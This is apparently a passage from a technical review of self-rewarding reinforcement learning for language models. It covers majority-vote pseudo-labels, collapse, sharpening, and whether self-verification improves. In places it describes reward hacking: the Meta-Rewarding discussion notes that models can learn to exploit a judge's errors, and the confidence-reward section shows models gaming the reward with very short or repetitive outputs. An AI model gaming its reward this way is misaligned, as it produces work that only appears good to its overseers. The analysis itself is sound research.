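Zuo and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a vote. Pseudo-label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward an answer key would have given. The two can differ widely, as in this invented group of ten rollouts on 17 × 24.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Reward from the key | Advantage from the vote |
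|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 398 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Five different wrong answers | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The pseudo-label is 398, which is wrong, yet half the rewards are right because the five scattered answers would also earn 0 under the correct label. TPR is 0/2 = 0 and FPR is 3/8, so J is −0.375. The update makes 398 more probable and every other answer less probable, including the correct one, 408. If more of the answers were scattered, with one rollout at 408, two at 398 and seven scattered, reward accuracy would rise to 70 per cent, but J would still be negative.

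If a group contains both right and wrong rollouts, J is 1 when the label is right and below 0 when it is wrong, but an average over problems can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose a batch has 100 problems with ten rollouts each. On 60 of the problems, eight rollouts give the correct answer, and the other 40 problems match the table. The pooled counts are as follows.

| | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
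|---|---|---|
| Match the pseudo-label | 480 | 120 |
| Do not match | 80 | 320 |

TPR is 480/560 = 0.86 and FPR is 120/440 = 0.27, so J is 0.58. Reward accuracy is 80 per cent and label accuracy is 60 per cent. J is −0.375 on 40 of the 100 problems, but a researcher who saw only the pooled J would expect steady learning. If the model learned each problem separately, accuracy would fall on those 40 and rise on the other 60.

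### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues ran Self-Rewarded Training on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from AIME exams up to 2023, and the 17,398 in DAPO. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American competition, and averaged its accuracy over the three. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's. When it trained on MATH or AIME problems, its peak matched the peak from training with the answer key, within statistical uncertainty. When it trained on DAPO, its peak was about 75 per cent of the final accuracy from training with the key.

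Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved with random rewards, so its improvement with majority-vote rewards is, alone, weak evidence that the votes were informative. He and colleagues found the same early match between votes and the answer key with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This makes the result more credible, although both models come from the Qwen family.

The second version of Shafayat and colleagues' paper adds the claim that training also improves the feedback for the next round. With majority voting, the quality of the feedback is the accuracy of the majority answer, which the first version had already measured in one setting. After the model trained on the unlabelled test problems themselves, its majority answer over 32 rollouts was right more often than before. The gains were limited, and larger on the larger test sets. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a bigger rise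 from Zuo and colleagues' experiments, where the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 rollouts was right on 66.4 per cent of MATH-500 before training and 85.2 per cent after.

By this measure, f(t+1) exceeds f(t), at least for a while. But MATH-500 was probably in this model's earlier training data. Majority accuracy also usually rises when single answers become more accurate, even if the model is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The vote contributes the difference between majority accuracy and single-answer accuracy, and this difference shrinks to zero as the rollouts converge on the same answer.

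On DAPO, test accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy from training with the answer key kept rising slowly. Runs on MATH also collapsed if they lasted more than two passes through the data. When a run collapsed, the self-assigned reward jumped and the model's output distribution moved abruptly away from the base model's. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random strings of tokens, followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

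### Sharpening

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the failures by sharpening, the concentration of a model's probability on answers it already favours. Their analysis starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best policy under that penalty gives it the probability

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

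With β = 1, the probability of the answer 398 in the first table would rise from 0.30 to 0.54, then 0.76, then 0.90, while that of the correct answer would fall from 0.20 to 0.03. Real updates go only part of the way at each step. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, that probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

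In the batch of 100 problems, complete sharpening would leave 60 problems with every rollout right and 40 with every rollout wrong. The accuracy of single answers would rise from 56 per cent to match label accuracy, which would stay at 60 per cent. Reward accuracy would fall from 80 to 60 per cent, because scattered wrong answers that used to earn a correct 0 would now match the incorrect labels. Reward accuracy can therefore fall while the model improves, so researchers also need label accuracy to interpret the fall.

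He and colleagues tested sharpening by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Sharpening on separate problems can't explain all the results. It would make the solver at most as accurate as the initial vote, yet in Zuo and colleagues' experiment the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the untrained model's vote. In Wilson and colleagues' own runs, the majority answer on held-out problems changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. Sharpening also doesn't explain why problems with different initial majorities all end up with the same answer, which can happen only if training on one problem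 changes the answers to others.

### Confidence rewards and the timing of collapse

The same rise and fall occurs when the reward is confidence instead of agreement. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO once with each of five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. All five runs eventually got worse, but in different ways.

| Reward | How the run fails |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with label accuracy holding up longer |
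| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with label accuracy holding up longer |
| Probability of the whole rollout | Answers become very short |
| Low entropy, averaged over tokens | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | Repetitive text |

Arithmetic explains the last three. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a rollout of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003, so a short answer gets a far higher reward. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but the model can then raise the average by adding predictable text, especially by repeating phrases it has just written.

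He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting affected only when the collapse happened. When they combined the most stable choices, the collapse came at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The number of training problems mattered more. In 600-step runs with majority voting, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues ran each of the smaller sizes with three seeds, and all of the 512-problem runs collapsed while none of the 32-problem runs did. Stability did not require accurate votes. In one run, they chose 32 problems on which almost every initial majority was wrong. No pseudo-label was right after step 100, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally.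 The model's divergence from its initial state was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512, which is a modest difference given how much the outcomes differed.

Models also differ in how long they train before failing. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, whereas a 1.5B Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent. This is a strict criterion. A wrong answer that differs from the majority earns 0, which counts as a correct reward, so reward accuracy can fall that low only if almost every rollout shares its group's wrong answer.

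Under settings that speed up collapse, the training step at which it occurred ranged from 14 to 195 among seven models. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, so a short self-training run could help developers choose a base model. The self-training runs used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training each with the key. He et al. describe the test as needing no true labels, but reward accuracy, as they define it, cannot be computed without them.

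### How errors combine across problems

Wilson and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect the update as a whole. For each of five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed the updates that votes and the answer key would produce from the same rollouts, and took the cosine between them. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Two answer-key updates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of each problem's contribution to the update is specific to that problem. The cosine was about the same between a vote update from one half and an answer-key update from the other. After correction for this sampling noise, the cosine between vote and answer-key updates was 1 within error for every model.

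Wrong labels do so little damage because their errors point in unrelated directions. The sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the sum of contributions that share a direction grows in proportion to the number of problems. Quadrupling a large batch therefore quadruples the useful signal but only doubles the error. At practical batch sizes, less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to a problem came from that problem's own contribution to the update. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but by a first-order estimate the vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them. For example, if the majority answer to 17 × 24 is 398, the other problems in the batch can still make the correct answer, 408, more likely.

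A control experiment tested whether the pattern of reward errors matters separately from their number. Randomly flipping up to 30 per cent of the answer key's rewards, which lowers J to as low as 0.4, shortened the update but did not change its direction. When the same share was flipped by a rule that gave the wrong reward to the longest correct and shortest incorrect rollouts, the update lost its original direction.

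The agreement holds for single updates, but small differences can add up over a run, and training with the key still ended with a higher majority accuracy on held-out problems. The comparison also excludes problems that all 16 rollouts got right or all got wrong (92 of the 256 in the main batch), because the answer key gives no update there. When all 16 are wrong, the vote can still reward a shared mistake, so the cosines don't cover some of the problems where voting is least reliable.

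Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies the case where errors do share a direction. In his model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The probability p of answering + depends on one parameter that belongs to the problem and one that all the problems share. The shared parameter stands for anything that moves every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With three rollouts per problem, a majority-vote update pushes the answer towards + by an average of

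p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose half the problems have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 0.4. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, and they cancel in the shared parameter. If chance then moves this parameter slightly towards +, so that the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. The net push is now positive, so the parameter moves further towards +. If the problems had started at 0.9 and 0.1, a similar shift would have produced a net push back. In general, the pushes amplify a shared bias when the problems are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79, and suppress it when p is outside that range.

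Whether the model collapses depends on which process is faster. Each problem's own parameter gets a signal only when that problem comes up, so a larger N slows sharpening and leaves the problems undecided for longer. The shared parameter gets a signal from every problem and grows at the same rate whatever N is. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F*/F)),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F the initial push on a problem and F* ≈ 0.096 the push at the boundary. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. For λ = 0.1 and problems that start at about p = 0.62, F is 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. That this resembles the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments is a coincidence, since Ding chose λ freely, but the model does reproduce the pattern of stability with few problems and collapse with many.

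Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to decide which half of a six-digit input has the larger sum. The network never collapsed when he built it without any parameter that could push all the answers the same way, but virtually every run collapsed when he added such a parameter back at sufficient strength. This is good causal evidence for a network with two possible answers, but not for a language model. The theory also predicted too few collapses. For one network it implied almost no amplification of a shared bias, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

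Ding also tried a bonus for giving the two answers equally often across the batch. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. An evaluator who checks only whether the answers remain varied would miss this failure.

### Do wrong labels cause the collapse?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on true labels, on majority labels, and on majority labels with the wrong ones masked so that those problems did not affect the update. Test performance remained stable when the wrong labels were masked, but without masking, the accuracy of the majority labels declined continually and test performance then dropped sharply.

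The order of events fits a loop in which wrong labels make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong labels. The masking result is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention. It does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, since masking also removes the problems the model finds hardest, and Shafayat and colleagues found that training on easier problems delays collapse by itself. Replacing the masked problems with equally hard ones that have true labels would separate the two effects.

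These results are compatible with the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues measured, because an error too small to change the direction of one update can accumulate over hundreds of them, particularly if the model sees the same problems repeatedly. Masking also removes the shared mistakes on problems with no correct rollout, which Wilson and colleagues' cosines exclude. Label accuracy gives an earlier warning than test scores, and checking it on a small labelled sample of the training problems would be enough for monitoring.

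### Preventing collapse

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, with their answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Performance on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there lost little. The method preserves the peak score but doesn't raise it. On DAPO, the peak was about three-quarters of the final score with the full answer key.

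Shafayat and colleagues also had the model vote once on every problem before training and used those votes as fixed labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that of Self-Rewarded Training with fresh votes. This counts against the practical value of bootstrapping here, because fresh labels should have led to better performance if the model's later votes were usefully better than its first ones.

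A third approach was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the base model's true accuracy or, without an answer key, by the size of its majorities. Both versions remained stable for three passes through the data and scored about as well as training with the answer key on all of DAPO. Both explanations of collapse predict this benefit, because large majorities are more often right and because problems with large majorities are also the confident ones that suppress a shared bias in Ding's model.

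Wang and colleagues instead request a few true labels during training. They rank problems by how much correcting the majority label would change the advantages, measured as the distance between a group's ten advantages under the majority label and its ten under the true label. With GRPO's scaling, this distance is 5.2 for the group in the first table. It is 0 if the majority is right, and 3.2 if the majority is wrong and no rollout is correct. The best problems to label are therefore those where the majority is wrong but some rollouts are right. Their method, CARE, tries to identify these problems before it sees the true labels, using small classifiers that take the spread of answers, the lengths of the rollouts and the model's internal activations as input. It keeps the majority labels most likely to be right, requests true labels for a fifth of the problems, and discards the rest.

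| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Majority vote, plus true labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The scores are average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks. CARE closes between 55 and 88 per cent of the gap between majority voting and the full answer key. True labels for a random fifth of the problems barely helped when majority labels covered the rest. The model did better when Wang and colleagues trained it on that fifth alone. The majority labels therefore lowered the model's scores in that setting, and much of CARE's advantage may come from discarding bad ones.

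Other methods avoid true labels altogether. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) use the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one. They penalise overconfident rollouts and problems on which the rollouts agree little, so a 3-to-2 majority like the one for 398 would no longer earn a full reward. They report relative gains in single-answer accuracy of up to 140.7 per cent on AIME 2025, 36.2 per cent on MMLU STEM (science and mathematics questions) and 19.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Because these gains are relative, the largest could mean a rise from only 5 per cent to 12. More informatively, they report that the method nearly matches training with true labels. This does not show that the method prevents collapse, because ordinary majority voting also comes close to training with true labels before it collapses.

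*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* attributes the failure to noise in the rewards, their dependence on the model's own predictions, and a tendency for wrong answers to be over-rewarded more than correct ones are under-rewarded. Its method, RLER, estimates rewards from an ensemble of models, mixes all-or-nothing rewards with graded ones, and selects training problems by how much the models disagree. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If they all miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58, they will agree on the wrong answer, 398, and the disagreement will be zero. Because several models supply the reward, the feedback is self-generated only in a looser sense.

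In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues replace the vote with self-reflective selection. They group the rollouts by final answer, summarise one rollout from each group, and ask the model which is the most plausible. In the example, 408 and 398 would each have one representative, so the three-to-two vote would no longer decide the label. With this method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1 to 55.8 per cent, 9.1 points more than with standard TTRL. That difference is fewer than three problems on the 30-problem exam. Wu, Tan and colleagues also report that the labels were substantially more accurate than majority labels, which is more direct evidence about the feedback. Because the model now chooses the label by explicitly judging its own answers, the labels will keep improving only if its judgement does.

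## Whether verdicts improve when the model is not trained to verify

When a model trains on its own verdicts, the verdicts determine which answers become more probable, but the update usually doesn't reward accurate verdicts. The verdicts can still become more accurate as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts.

### The first claim that judging improves by itself

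In 2024, Yuan and colleagues reported this side effect in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Each iteration of their loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. It scores every response out of 5, using a written rubric.
3. A program pairs the response that has the highest score with the one that has the lowest.
4. Training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second.

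The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let r₊ be the current probability of the preferred response divided by its probability before the iteration, and r₋ the same ratio for the rejected response. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (log r₊ − log r₋)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the first probability and halving the second lowers the loss to 0.63. The text of the judgements does not appear in the formula, so DPO on these pairs does not train the model to judge.

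Even so, the model ranked pairs of responses in the same order as people did 78.7 per cent of the time in iteration 1 and 81.7 per cent in iteration 3. The test uses the same responses in every iteration, as in one column of the checkpoint grid, so changes in the solver's answers cannot explain the rise.

This is modest evidence of improvement. If the two figures came from separate random samples, each sample would need about 1,350 pairs for a three-point rise to exceed its 95 per cent margin of error, although testing both models on the same pairs narrows that margin. The model had also learned to judge from human-ranked responses before it started training on its own scores. The test leaves out the model's own responses, which are the ones it scores during training.

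### Training on judgements of judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) identifies the lack of judge training as a major limitation of this loop. If the responses improve but the judging does not, training can saturate, or the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. To address this, the paper adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same response.

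The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model wrote 7 responses and judged each one 11 times. A program then picked the response whose scores varied most, and the meta-judge compared the judgements of that response in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. To correct for any bias towards the judgement shown first, wins in the favoured position counted for less. If 60 per cent of wins went to the judgement shown first, a win in that position counted 0.4 and a win in the second position counted 0.6. The program converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and DPO then made the highest-rated judgement more probable relative to the lowest-rated one.

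The model is therefore trained to judge, but on labels it made itself. No step compares a judgement with the truth. If all 11 judgements contain the same mistake, the meta-judge cannot correct it by choosing among them.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its method improves the model's ability to judge, which it tests separately from the quality of the model's responses. The first test uses 190 held-out prompts with 580 responses ranked by people. The second uses responses written by the initial model, which resemble those the judge evaluates in training, but its reference is a GPT-4 model's judgements rather than human rankings. Agreement with GPT-4 could rise because the judge becomes more accurate or because it comes to share GPT-4's preferences, so the human rankings are the better check on accuracy.

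It also ran the self-rewarding loop under the same conditions, which isolates the effect of training the judge. The table shows win rates, corrected for response length, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday prompts.

| Iteration | Self-rewarding (%) | With meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

The model with the meta-judge was trained to judge only in the first two iterations. Its win rate was 0.6 points higher than the plain loop's after the third iteration and 4.0 points higher after the fourth, when the plain loop had almost stopped improving. This fits the idea that a better judge postpones saturation, but most of the lead appeared in a single iteration, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The win rates are also only indirect evidence about the judge, because they measure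 the quality of the responses.

### The gap over repeated rounds

The generation–verification gap is a more direct measure because it shows how much a model's verdicts improve its current answers. Song and colleagues tracked it while Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on their own accepted answers to GSM8K. When the models reasoned in writing before each verdict, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models. When the 7B model instead scored answers by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", the gap was near zero after one round.

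The gap can vanish without the verifier getting worse. Suppose the verifier from the running example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6, judges 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, and always gives the same answer the same verdict. It accepts 660 answers, of which 180 are correct. If the solver learns to write only the accepted answers, in the same proportions, its accuracy rises from 20 to 27 per cent. The verifier now accepts everything the solver writes, including the remaining errors, so TPR and FPR are both 1, J is 0, and filtering adds nothing. On the original 1,000 answers, the verifier's J is still 0.30.

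The model could keep learning from its verdicts only if it started noticing those errors, and the experiment gives little evidence that it did. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among many attempts also fell from round to round. Song and colleagues suggest this may happen because the model fails to recognise rare correct answers. Once those answers disappear from the rollouts, better verdicts in a later round cannot select them.

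Accuracy alone would have made the results look better. The 7B and 14B models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap could explain, because training taught them to write answers in the required format.

### What the theory guarantees

Song and colleagues also state when a round of this kind must improve the solver. Suppose the new model copies the reweighted answers with an error of at most ε in accuracy. Then

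a(t+1) − a(t) ≥ gap(t) − ε.

On a single problem, the gap equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its correctness, divided by the average weight. The gap is therefore positive if the verdicts give correct answers a higher average weight than incorrect ones on every problem. The solver improves if the gap is larger than the copying error.

This guarantee applies only to the solver and only for one round. Summing the inequality over many rounds gives a total gain of at least the sum of the gaps minus the sum of the copying errors. If the gap starts at 8 points and halves each round, the sum of the gaps never exceeds 16 points. The inequality doesn't imply that the next gap will be positive, so applying it over many rounds requires already having an answer to the bootstrapping question.

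Sun and colleagues try to predict the whole course of training. They write U_s for the solver's uncertainty, which is the average negative log-probability of its answers, and U_v for the uncertainty of the answers that it selects as best. Lower values count as better. Both fall at rates that depend on the difference between them:

dU_s/dt = −α × E, dU_v/dt = −β × E, with E ≈ k × (U_s − U_v) − b.

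The theory assumes that the selected answers start with lower uncertainty and that the solver improves faster than the verifier (α > β). Both uncertainties then level off exponentially. For example, take U_s = 1.0, U_v = 0.6, k = 1 and b = 0. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, both converge to 0.4. With β = 0, the verifier stays at 0.6 and the solver stops there too, so in this model the solver can end up better than its initial verifier only if β is positive.

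The exponential curves fit the uncertainties well in many of the experiments, explaining more than 90 per cent of the variance. But a positive β would be weak evidence of better verdicts. Training minimises U_v by raising the probability of the selected answers, so U_v would tend to fall even if the model had selected those answers at random.

Lower uncertainty does not always come with higher accuracy. In most settings the two were negatively correlated, as the theory requires, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. On MATH, both Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini reached a stage where uncertainty and accuracy fell together. Sun and colleagues suspect that wrong answers with low uncertainty had misdirected the training.

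The clearest failure came from Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. The accuracy of its selected answers declined during training, and after 8 of the 10 epochs it was lower than the accuracy of a single sampled answer, which means selection was worse than choosing at random. The selection rule may be the cause, rather than the verdicts. It first discards answers with low scores, then takes the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per token. Sun and colleagues point out that this favours long answers, which are more likely to contain repetition. Rewards for average token confidence lead to repetitive text for a similar reason. To find out whether the verdicts had deteriorated, researchers would have to measure their TPR and FPR before applying the uncertainty rule.

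### Why the task matters

The gap also depends on whether a question is easier to check than to answer. The table shows Song and colleagues' results for untrained Qwen-2 models on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
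| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.79 | 2.1 | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.28 | 8.8 | 16.99 |

A model that does not know a fact has little basis for checking it, so the gap is close to zero at every model size. A Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model could take advantage of this. The smaller models apparently could not reason well enough to follow the rules even when checking.

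Larger models also verified better in another comparison. Song and colleagues kept the solver fixed and found that the gap grew with the verifier's size. The gap shrank as the solver became stronger when they kept the verifier fixed, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. These comparisons are between separately pre-trained models, so they show that more capable models tend to judge better, but not whether a model's judging improves when it trains on its own answers.

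Factual questions give one clear example of verdicts that improve without verification training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The training text had ten paraphrased sentences per fact and no questions. The tests measured whether each model could supply the answer, accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

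Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. The score was balanced accuracy, so a model could not do well by accepting everything. The result confirms that models can learn to verify without training on verdicts. But these models learned from new text that contained the facts, which a closed loop does not supply.

The near-zero gaps in the Natural Questions experiment are consistent with this result, because the two tests use different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their test, while the Qwen models judged answers they had written themselves. A model is likely to find its own wrong answers plausible, which makes them harder to reject, just as "London" is much harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France. The amount of training text about a fact also matters. With very little, models can neither state nor verify the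 fact. With somewhat more, they can verify it but not state it, and with plenty they can do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same sequence in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models when they asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how widely people write about them.

When the eight models continued training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually and settled at a higher level. When new sentences gave a different answer to a known question, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

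This second result matters for measurement because a test on a model's current answers alone can miss its wrong verdicts on old mistakes. Suppose a model used to answer a question with A, which is wrong, and now answers B, which is correct, but accepts both when asked to verify them. Its verdicts on its current answers are all correct, since those answers are all B. On the answers of an earlier checkpoint, which are all A, its false positive rate is 1. Training can therefore correct a model's answers without correcting its verdict on the old mistake.

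### Training only to solve

A model that gets better at solving problems might also get better at checking solutions, even if it learns no new facts. Chen and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on DAPO-Math-17K. The reward depended only on whether the model's solution was right according to the answer key. After training, the models judged a fixed set of solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

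| Model | Verdict accuracy before (%) | After solution-only training (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | +4.4 |

The changes average out to almost zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model that gets better at solving problems does not get correspondingly better at verifying its own answers. The table supports a slightly different conclusion, that judging does not improve reliably. The 7B model's gain is about as large as the 3B model's loss, and one result for each size is not enough to distinguish an effect of size from chance variation between training runs.

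Raw accuracy also makes the results uncertain. Even on a fixed set, where the share of correct answers stays the same, a model that becomes more lenient can gain accuracy without judging any better. Suppose 70 per cent of the solutions are correct, and training raises a verifier's TPR from 0.7 to 0.8 and its FPR from 0.4 to 0.5. Accuracy rises from 67 to 71 per cent, while J stays at 0.3. A shift like this could produce a gain like the 7B model's, and the opposite shift could produce a loss like the 3B model's. Reporting TPR and FPR would show whether the models' ability to judge changed or only their leniency.

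The 1.5B model scored below 50 per cent both before and after training. A program that always gave the more common correct verdict would score at least 50 per cent on any set of yes-or-no questions. Part of the shortfall could come from verdicts in an unreadable format.

Chen and colleagues base their general claim largely on curves showing that the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers did not improve. These curves matter to the claim because a self-rewarding loop would use such verdicts as feedback. However, the 1.5B model is the smallest of the three, and the table gives a reason to expect the 7B model to behave differently.

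Two further tests support the claim. In the first, the 1.5B model sampled several solutions per problem and combined a majority vote with its own verdicts on them, which should improve on the vote alone if the verdicts are informative. After solution-only training, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2 to 53.0 per cent on MATH-500 and from 15.8 to 13.6 per cent on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was zero with or without the verdicts, and accuracy on OlympiadBench rose by 0.2 points. These changes are small, but they are no evidence that the model had become useful at judging its own work.

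The second test measured whether models notice errors while they reason. Another language model inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model under test had to continue from there. Solution-only training raised the success rate only slightly. Training on verification labels raised it much more, so the model was able to learn the task.

### A closed loop on logic puzzles

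Qi and colleagues used models' own verdicts to train them on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged every solution several times. A solution counted as right if at least 60 per cent of its verdicts were "correct", and as wrong if at most 40 per cent were. The researchers discarded solutions in between and used DPO to train the model to prefer accepted solutions over rejected ones. They also tried stricter and looser thresholds.

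Gemma 3 4B's verdicts were initially poor. On a balanced sample of 100 solutions, it accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. TPR was 0.52 and FPR 0.42, so J was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. Nevertheless, one round of training on such verdicts raised the model's accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people from 31.0 to 40.7 per cent. As the theory of noisy rewards predicts, weak verdicts can be enough to improve a model if they accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

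The model's verdicts on the training puzzles were more accurate after this round, and a higher share of correct solutions cannot explain the improvement. The model's success on small puzzles rose from 62.0 to 70.9 per cent. If TPR and FPR had stayed at the values above, this rise would have lowered raw verdict accuracy by about half a point, because this verifier is slightly better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it may not extend beyond the training puzzles, since a model that has practised a puzzle can check a solution by recalling the answer it now prefers.

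If the better verdicts were useful for further learning, accuracy should have kept rising in later rounds. In the best sequence of thresholds, it went from 40.7 to 43.3 and then to 44.1 per cent. The last gain is smaller than the 1.9-point standard deviation between test runs, and other thresholds in the third round lowered accuracy, in one case to 40.4 per cent. Choosing the best threshold also requires true answers, so these figures overstate what a loop without them would achieve.

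With oracle labels, the same model reached 53.3 per cent after two stages of training, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The comparable figure for self-training on the same two stages was 44.8 per cent. After a single stage, the model reached 46.6 per cent with oracle labels and 40.7 per cent with self-training.

Qi and colleagues ran one experiment that separates the solver's skill from the verifier's. They trained the 4B model on the small puzzles with oracle labels, which made it a better solver than any of the self-trained versions, and then trained it on the larger puzzles with its own verdicts. Its accuracy went from 46.6 per cent to between 45.4 and 48.0, depending on the threshold. With oracle labels in the second stage, it reached 53.3, so the model could still improve substantially, but not by training on its own verdicts. This agrees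 with the finding that better solving does not reliably bring better checking, on a task where contamination is unlikely.

Written criticism worked better for larger models. With this method, the model judges a solution, writes feedback and revises the solution. A revision enters the training data only if the model rejected the old solution and accepts the new one. The table compares the outcomes after one stage of training on small puzzles, using the best threshold for each Gemma model's verdicts.

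| Model | Before training (%) | Own verdicts (%) | Criticism and revision (%) | Oracle labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

Criticism and revision gave the 12B model 87 per cent of the gain from oracle labels, the 4B model 72 per cent and the 1B model none. Qi and colleagues report that small models often made correct solutions wrong when revising them. Qwen2.5-7B obtained only 16 per cent of the possible gain, far less than the smaller Gemma 4B, so size does not fully explain the differences. Qwen's lower starting accuracy may matter more, since the verifier has few correct solutions to find when the solver is rarely right.

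The 12B result is the most favourable for closed-loop training, but it concerns the solver. Revision improves the answers in the training data, so it can help even if the verdicts do not change. One stage of oracle training is also a weaker baseline than two, which raised the 4B model to about the level the 12B model reached after one stage.

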